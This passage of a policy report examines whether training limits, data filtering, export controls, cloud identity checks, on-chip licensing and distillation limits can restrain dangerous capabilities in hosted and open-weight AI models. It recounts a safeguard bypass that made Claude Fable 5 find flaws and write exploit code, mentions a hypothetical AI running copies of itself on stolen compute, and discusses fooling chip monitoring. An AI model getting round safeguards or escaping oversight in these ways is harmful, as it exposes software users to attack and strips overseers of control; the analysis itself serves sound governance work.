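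Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on practical tasks like those involved in making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is about four people and five people respectively, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion.

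The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. But the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. People with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps.

Someone can follow correct instructions and still fail, because laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. The trial is the best evidence that this difficulty still protected people in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about the end of 2026, because the models have improved a great deal and a trial this long is always out of date by the time its results appear.

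People can already download models that provide much of whatever help general models give. The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading American closed models in biology and refused none of the sensitive tasks. CAISI also found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer who wants to publish weights safely could keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those threats and about as well on everything else. They also resisted attempts to add the knowledge later, even after further training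 on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, and were over ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods.

Filtering has a serious gap, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in a prompt. A model connected to a search engine might also find such information, so filtering protects best against users who don't know what to look for.

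Later research suggests that filtering could work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents to remove medical knowledge, which they used as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. The filtered model was still small by 2026 standards, and nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

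The method is less reliable for specialised models. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) later fine-tuned it on data about human viruses and recovered a limited amount of the missing predictive ability. On one test the model scored 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

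Controls on training can do more than limit its size. For example, a government could require filtering by every developer who plans to publish weights, however much compute the run uses. The requirement would have to be in place before training, and it would not affect GLM-5.2 or any other model that people already have.

### Specialised models and the DNA order

Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, has 40 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each unit of data, that took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold and about a fiftieth of California's. AlphaFold 2, the widely used version of the protein predictor, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. A threshold low enough to cover such models would have to apply specifically to biological data, as the one in the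 rescinded American order did, and would then also cover much ordinary medical research.

In 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used specialised models called Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people and may be useful against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The scientists had expertise and equipment that a novice would lack. Today's specialised models therefore mainly extend what skilled people can do, but a general model that can operate them for a user could make that expertise less necessary.

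Both kinds of misuse usually involve ordering synthetic DNA, and suppliers can screen those orders whichever tool the buyer used. But AI can make screening harder. Microsoft scientists and their colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening programs missed many AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. Before publishing, they worked with the programs' developers on an update, after which the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to remain harmful. The tests took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would have worked.

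The repair took months, even though everyone involved cooperated and no attacker was known to be using the weakness. It protects only customers of the companies that install it. The US government's 2024 screening rules applied to buyers with federal research money, so private buyers could still choose a supplier that didn't screen. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the rules.

### What a halt to larger runs would change

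Suppose again that no developer exceeded the largest training run so far. GLM-5.3 would still turn a browser fix into an attack for about $1,000, and for less as running models became cheaper. Open-weight models would also keep improving for some time. Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without a new base model, and a company behind the leaders could train a much larger model than its last one within the limit. Open-weight models might therefore eventually match today's best closed models.

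The halt would hold back another jump in hacking ability like the one Mythos Preview brought, to the extent that such a jump depends on a larger training run. This could help defenders, because a model of a given ability can find only so many flaws in a given program. If the best models stopped improving, defenders who kept finding and fixing flaws would begin to run out of ones that any attacker's model could find, provided that programmers didn't add new ones as quickly. While models keep improving, each generation finds flaws that the last one missed, and the backlog grows again. Defenders would also go without better models during a halt, but in 2026 they already had more findings than they could deal with.

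In biology, a halt would still let people get advice from existing models and use the specialised models that scientists have published. It would barely restrict new specialised models either. Epoch AI's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4 implies a training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a successor to Evo 2 could use 200 times as much compute as Evo 2 did without exceeding the largest run so far. Even the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would allow another AlphaFold 2, although it would rule out another Evo 2.

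A halt might prevent the development of a general model good enough to guide a novice through the laboratory work that nearly everyone in the 2025 trial failed to complete. Nobody knows whether that would require a larger training run. Existing models might become good enough with more post-training or with software that lets them monitor an experiment through a camera. If so, the supplier who receives the DNA order would be more likely to stop an attack than any limit on training.

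## Whether control over computing power can reach models already in use

Every AI model runs on chips that someone owns, so a government that missed its chance to control a model's training might still control the machines that run it. This works when a company hosts the model on servers it controls, but much less well once people can download the model, because even an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights runs on two servers.

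### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from accessing either model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the ban as applying inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, and would face financial and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

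Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit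 code.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in playing the finding down. If the results are accurate, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used a Chinese model that the letter didn't cover. But the tests concern one technique, and officials may have feared that someone would find a more serious one.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models,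 faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for official research.

The case shows how much control a host has over a model. Anthropic withdrew a model worldwide in an evening, changed its behavior without retraining it, and restored access. A government can sometimes get a similar result just by asking. DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

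But the method was crude, because it cut off every honest customer when only a few might misuse the models. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the cutoff hurt defenders who were using the models against hackers. Officials also had wide discretion. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking ability. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for using any such power.

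### Whether access is an export

American export controls cover technology as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law can treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

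Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis depends on what the government was controlling. The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights of a hosted model would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people the company needed to repair the safeguards. Some outputs might also count as technology if they contained the information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet is an export.

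Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code, and Commerce itself wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the essay argues that an expert can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, even though it applied to nearly every foreigner.

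In the government's favour, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Loveless adds that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which ended the dispute without settling the legal question. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The critics can fairly ask why the House needed the bill if existing law already covered such use. But their objection is to one statute. If Congress passed a clear law, the technical ability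 to withdraw a hosted model would be the same as it was in June.

### How much hardware a downloaded model needs

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Hardware is one possible chokepoint, so it matters how much hardware a user needs.

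The main constraint is memory. A model with N weights, each stored in b bits, takes up N × b / 8 bytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the company released the model's 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format. Moonshot had trained the model to work at that precision, so downloaders do not have to compress it. The weights should therefore take up 1.4 terabytes.

The actual files are slightly bigger, partly because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights and partly because Moonshot kept some of the model at higher precision. The cloud company Hyperstack measured them at 1.56 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, holds 1.13 terabytes, so the model needs two. Together they hold 2.26 terabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is processing.

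People have done this. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its developers' set-up recipe, *Kimi K3*, lists the H200 as verified and uses two servers. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a successful set-up with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip. With newer chips, one server is enough. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as the easiest option.

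The model also runs on older chips. Hyperstack ran it on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour, and it was answering questions eleven minutes after the software started. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Northflank (2026), but that advice is for businesses with many users at once.

Further compression reduces the requirement again, usually at some cost in quality. An outside group has published *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, which at 2.5 bits per weight would need about 0.88 terabytes and fit on a single H200 server. Smaller models need far less:

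| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | Two servers of eight H200s |
| Kimi K3, compressed | 2.8 trillion | 2.5 | 0.88 TB | One such server |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 8 | 0.67 TB | One such server |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 4 | 0.06 TB | One 80-gigabyte chip |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, compressed | 35 billion | 4 | 0.02 TB | A high-end gaming card |

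Memory is a bigger obstacle than speed because of how developers now build large models. Kimi K3 consists mostly of 896 "experts", or blocks of weights, and uses only 16 of them for each token. All the experts have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones, but each token uses only 104 billion weights. At two operations per weight, that is about 2.1 × 10^11 operations per token.

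### Harms that need a few chips and harms that need thousands

A harmful use of AI is easier to notice through its hardware the more times the model has to run. Suppose a criminal uses Kimi K3 for one attack of 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed per run in its simulated network. That takes about 2.1 × 10^19 operations. Sixteen chips performing 10^15 operations a second could in theory finish in 22 minutes. In practice they would take much longer, because a model writes its tokens one after another and the chips spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. But even several days of work on two servers would look like any small company's use of AI. So would a request for laboratory advice or a single fake image.

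A government that wanted Kimi K3 to read everything 100 million people write would need it to process a trillion tokens a day, assuming 10,000 tokens per person. This takes about 2.1 × 10^23 operations, which would occupy 2,400 chips at full speed, or several thousand at realistic speeds. A cluster that size needs a data centre and a lot of power, and a supplier or a foreign government could refuse to provide the chips.

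Even there, the control is weaker than it looks, because the government could screen the messages with a small model and use the large one only on those flagged as suspicious. A model with only a billion weights would be much worse at understanding the messages, but it could do this screening with about 23 chips running at full speed.

Officials can already find most of the organisations that need thousands of chips. A company that runs a companion chatbot for millions of teenagers has an address, a bank account and an app in the app stores, so regulators can act on it directly, and controlling its chips adds little. Control over large clusters is more useful when ordinary law cannot reach the operator, as with a hostile state or an AI system running thousands of copies of itself on stolen computing capacity.

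### Identity checks by cloud companies

Anyone who doesn't own enough chips can rent them, so one proposal is to make cloud companies check their customers, much as banks do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, proposes that these companies protect the models on their servers, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules. A provider would confirm who a customer is and who ultimately owns the business, compare the names with official lists, and refuse or report anyone who fails.

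In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American providers to identify their foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. It had not finalised the rule by late 2025. The narrower remote-access rule that took effect in November 2026 targets data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Checks like these would help investigators after an attack, because a record would show who had rented the machines. They would also deter some careless criminals. But a provider can't tell from a customer's name what they will do with a server, and a determined group could use a front company or a provider in a country without the rule. Checking every customer who rents two servers would also require an enormous number of students, laboratories and small firms to hand over identity documents.

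Checking nationality is harder still. Anthropic, a company with every commercial reason to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, could not do it overnight.

### Telling what a chip is doing

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers can distinguish large-scale training from inference, and estimate roughly how much compute the training used, without reading the customer's work. Providers largely have the necessary information already, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In a big training run, thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks and constantly exchange updates to the weights. Chips that serve users are busier during the day, and small groups of them can work independently.

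Monitoring traffic and power use helps to enforce a limit on training, but it can't distinguish harmful uses of a finished model from harmless ones, because writing a phishing email and writing a newsletter produce almost identical patterns.

Barnett describes two ways to go further if governments ever had to contain an existing dangerous model. Monitors could look for prohibited work, such as developing a biological weapon or automating AI research, or they could check that chips were running only approved models. One way to check the models is to record a random sample of prompts and answers, rerun the prompts on trusted machines with the approved weights, and compare the answers. Small numerical differences between chips complicate the comparison, and researchers are still working on methods that allow for them.

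Both options would burden ordinary users. To recognise weapons research, a person or program would have to inspect prompts that might include medical records or details of a company's unreleased products. Checking the model would expose much less, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so every hospital or university that adapted a model would need approval for its own version. If states didn't trust the monitoring at all, Barnett says, they could as a last resort switch chips off and let their rivals' inspectors confirm it. The states would also lose the benefits of the existing models.

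Large training runs are still much easier to recognise than crimes. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues included monitoring that protects privacy among their proposals, but warned that some of the proposals still needed fundamental research.

### Location checks and licences inside chips

Some proposals build controls into the chip, such as a location check based on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, an answer that quick shows that the chip hasn't been moved to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't by itself show that the chip has been moved, since a bad connection can cause the same delay.

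By December 2025 Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security bill, which Amodei supports, would require some form of location check on advanced chips that American companies export, but it had not become law by late November 2026. Location checks are a promising way to catch smuggling, but they do nothing about the misuse of chips that are where they are supposed to be.

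A licensing feature would be more powerful. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid licence, a digitally signed file that expired after a set time. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a buyer who had resold chips illegally or wouldn't admit inspectors. The basic mechanism is not new, since Intel has already sold server processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock, but compulsory licensing for AI chips is still a proposal.

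The danger is that whoever controls the licences can shut down other people's computers. Anyone who stole the signing key could do the same, and a mistake could disable a hospital's systems. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any and argued that kill switches in chips would help hackers. If foreign buyers suspected such features anyway, some would buy chips from other countries, and the licences would control fewer machines.

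Sastry and colleagues also discuss physically limiting how fast chips can communicate with each other. This would make it hard to train a large model across thousands of chips. But small groups of chips would still work well, and a small group is enough to run a downloaded model.

### Limits on clusters outside monitored sites

The strictest proposal, from Scher and colleagues, would allow at most 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100 equivalent. The two servers that run Kimi K3 contain 16 H200s in total, so they would be legal to run without monitoring.

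The proposal deliberately permits this, so governments would need a tighter limit to reach existing models too. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to guard against people training a large model across many small sites. A one-terabyte cap would also keep Kimi K3 in its released form off these clusters, but not its compressed version, DeepSeek-R1 or any smaller model. To reach gpt-oss-120B, governments would have to register single chips.

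Sastry and colleagues, by contrast, recommend excluding small-scale computing from control altogether to protect privacy. The same two servers can't be both exempt under this safeguard and subject to a limit on open-weight models. Better monitoring wouldn't resolve this conflict, because officials would have to watch more and more people, which is the problem Toner describes.

### When a model improves by running longer

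Reasoning models make the hardware more important because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and often do better when those chains are longer. If a hard problem takes a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, each attempt needs about a thousand times as much computation. Users can also run many attempts and keep the best.

Toby Ord argued in 2025 that stolen or published weights are less valuable if a model needs a lot of computing power to perform at its best. Someone with sixteen chips could still run the model, but not for as long or in as many copies as it needs to be most capable. A control on large clusters would then limit what people can do with existing models, which a limit on training can't.

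ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* concluded that American chip controls had concentrated on training and overlooked inference. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, shows why the two need different rules. It does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100 but has more memory and faster access to it. Slow arithmetic is a serious handicap in training but matters less for generating text, where speed often depends on how quickly the chip can read the model's weights. Moonshot's notes on Kimi K3 mention H20s in the setup for two of its published tests.

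Ord also pointed out that watching the largest data centres is less reliable for inference than for training. Training works best on one tightly connected cluster, but an operator can divide inference among many separate sites.

The advantage is also temporary for any particular ability. Suppose a dangerous task takes a model running on 1,000 chips today. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues estimated, better algorithms alone would cut the requirement about 63-fold, to sixteen chips, in just under four years. If the requirement fell as fast as total costs, that would take about two to two and a half years. The delay is useful to defenders, but it only applies to tasks that initially need a large cluster.

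### The chips already in use

New rules usually apply to new chips, and a great many chips have already been sold. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips already sold had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, and that this total was doubling about every seven months.

These chips last for years. Large technology companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, and a chip can work for longer than that. The V100, which Puri found on eBay, first went on sale in 2017. Meta's training of its Llama 3 models gives a rough idea of how often chips fail under heavy use. Over 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, a rate equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or a repair. Even if 9% failed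 for good every year, more than 60% would still be running after five years.

How much this delays a new control depends on the control's purpose. If the stock kept doubling every seven months and every new chip had a location check, chips without one would make up only about 9% of the world's capacity after two years. Frontier developers replace their hardware quickly, so a rule about new chips would reach them soon.

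For small users, however, the number of old chips matters, not their share of the total. Nearly all existing chips belong to companies that can account for them. But if one in ten thousand of the 15 million went missing, those 1,500 chips could run more than 90 copies of Kimi K3 if they had the memory of an H200. Manufacturers could offer location software for some older chips as an update, but the owner would have to install it, and someone running a downloaded model on an offline machine could decline.

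## Whether chip restrictions delay the next open-weight models

Nobody can recall the weights of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but training their successors takes chips. A government that restricts chips may therefore affect when better models arrive, even if it can't control the ones people have already downloaded. The US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, in place since 2022, are the best available test of this idea because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

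Even fully successful chip restrictions would have gained limited time in 2026. By Raschka's figures for early December, the lag would have been about three months longer if the best downloadable model had been Amazon's Ergo instead of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those three months would usefully extend the buffer of about half a year in hacking, but they would be lost if an American company released an open-weight model as good as Moonshot's.

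### American controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits, such as the H800, and BIS restricted those too in October 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. According to Quartz (2026), this may have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent (BIS, 2026). Policy on direct sales had already loosened. Since 15 January 2026, officials have considered exports of chips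 such as the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries without importing them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to end this. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places.

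Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, converts this to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. It also applies to changes of use after delivery, so an owner who bought chips to serve European customers needs a licence before renting a large block of them to Moonshot. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to American chips in future.

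The second part of the rule deals with smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

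### What the rule leaves out

Online shops and social media companies may still rent any number of chips for systems that recommend products and posts. Anyone may also rent Chinese companies a number of chips below the threshold, which still allows a good deal of training. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, in about two months on 2,048 H800s. The H800 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so the same run would take about five months on 750 H100s.

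A current flagship would take much longer to train. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, compared with V3's 37 billion, so training it on the same amount of text would take about 2.8 times as much compute. That would take more than 14 months on 750 H100s, and probably longer in practice, since Moonshot probably used more text than DeepSeek. A company could rent 750 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, but a training run across them would need fast links, and linked data centres count as one. The threshold is therefore fairly well chosen to slow flagship models. It does almost nothing to limit the use of models already released, because running them takes far fewer chips.

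The rule also leaves a large gap inside the United States. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues at the chip research company SemiAnalysis (2026), points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

### Signs that the restrictions hurt

The most direct evidence is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date and then hoped to finish by the end of the year. One source said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing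 power. Cornelißen calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027.

These reports describe one delay that has happened and two that might. GLM-5.5 missed its November date, but the chip rule can't be the main cause, because it took effect on 19 November and gives existing services another 90 days. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at American companies. The effects of the chip rule are forecasts, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule permits small rentals and lets officials license larger ones.

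Other evidence suggests that chip supply has tightened. Before the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, and that racks of B300 chips were selling for $2.8 million on the black market. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

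The Business Times reports that the ordinary price of renting a B300 fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. More expensive smuggled chips and cheaper legal rentals are what we would expect if Chinese buyers were losing access to the legal market. But rental prices can fall for other reasons, and a month of prices is limited evidence.

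### Cheap training, Kimi K3 and smuggled chips

DeepSeek's V3 model shows that good engineering can partly make up for a shortage of advanced chips, but it is weak evidence of what a company could do without them. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million. Many people concluded that a Chinese company no longer needed many advanced chips and declared the controls a failure. But the figure covered only the final run, not earlier research and experiments, and V3 was trained on H800s, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China until late 2023.

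Kimi K3 is the stronger counterexample because it came out in July 2026, after almost four years of controls. It has more than four times as many weights as V3. But Cornelißen cites The Information's report that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive for developing it. If that's right, Kimi K3 is evidence of a gap in the controls and some reason to expect that closing the gap will matter.

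The gap at China's own border may be larger. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million chips at the power use Sastry and colleagues give for the H100. The true number depends on the mix of chips and on whether the estimate includes cooling. But even 10,000 H100s could repeat the V3-sized exercise above for a model like Kimi K3 in about a month.

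Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of the difference is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. Nanos and colleagues think many of the machines are AI servers because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each. They call this data "infallible", which overstates an inference from average prices, but such expensive machines would be hard to explain any other way.

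Moonshot depends on renting chips abroad even though China has many, probably because the chips in China belong to many different owners and the largest technology companies want them for their own products. A national stock of a million chips doesn't help a start-up that can't assemble ten thousand of them in one place. The controls may therefore hit Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish strong open-weight models, harder than they hit China's AI industry as a whole.

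Chinese-made chips could eventually replace Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's for inference. That evidence is old, and Chinese chips and software have improved since. The November rule is also meant to slow the shift to Chinese-made chips, by making it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers without American approval.

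A chip shortage that delays a developer's next flagship model may not delay dangerous new abilities, because the developer can also release a model that needs less new training. On 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. GLM-5.5 is planned to have about 3 trillion. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. A developer's claim about its own model is weak evidence, but GLM-5.3 had already become much better at hacking without a new base model.

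### Distillation as a second supply line

A company with too few chips can also use distillation, in which it sends another company's hosted model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Worked solutions to hard problems are especially useful because the weaker model doesn't have to find them by trial and error. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts. If the company then publishes its own model's weights, some of the hosted model's ability becomes available to everyone without the host's safeguards, even though nobody has stolen the hosted model's weights.

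In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining, but it could help in post-training, where a small number of excellent examples can make a large difference. OpenAI made similar allegations against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress the same month. Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and outsiders can't inspect the accounts.

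American companies have since made distillation harder. Hosts can close suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer may ask, and show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. The Reuters sources say that such efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese development. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot responded when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. A blocked developer can switch to another host with a comparable model, so these measures work only as well as the weakest defence among such hosts.

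The delay caused by chip restrictions is hard to separate from the delay caused by limits on distillation, because chips and distillation can partly replace each other. A company that can copy good answers needs fewer chips to find them, and a company with plenty of chips can generate and check its own. In late 2026 Chinese developers began to lose access to both. The combined effect may be larger than either restriction would have had alone, and if so, there is no correct way to divide the delay between them. Neither supporters of chip controls nor people who think account checks by American companies would be enough can therefore credit their preferred measure with all of GLM-5.5's delay.

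### Where export controls can act

Khawam's argument about chokepoints depends on when a model is published, because the developer loses control of it after that. He begins with the June directive, which Anthropic could obey because it hosted the models. On this argument, a government can act at several points before an open-weight model is published but at very few afterwards.

| Stage | What a government can restrict | Main way round it |
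|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Smuggling, Chinese-made chips |
| Renting chips | Large rentals in overseas data centres | Small rentals, data centres in the United States |
| Learning from hosted models | Foreign developers' access to them | False accounts, less careful hosts |
| Publishing weights | Release by developers under its jurisdiction | Developers in other countries |
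| Running downloaded weights | Very large clusters | A few servers are enough |

The first three act on what a developer needs, so they can work against a company in Beijing that would never obey an American order. They also have to keep working for each new model. Once a model is published, restricting the file is no longer useful, and American export rules have long excluded much information and software that is already public. That leaves restrictions on hardware. The November rule mentions running advanced models as well as training them. It could make it harder for a Chinese company to serve millions of users from abroad, but it can't affect someone with two servers.

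The dispute over the June directive showed that the law is less developed for access to hosted models than for the other chokepoints. A rule aimed at distillation could be much narrower than that directive. For example, it could require hosts to verify only the few customers who collect answers in very large volumes. Hosts already have a commercial reason to verify these customers, so a legal duty would matter mainly for hosts that otherwise wouldn't.

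### Control at the moment of release

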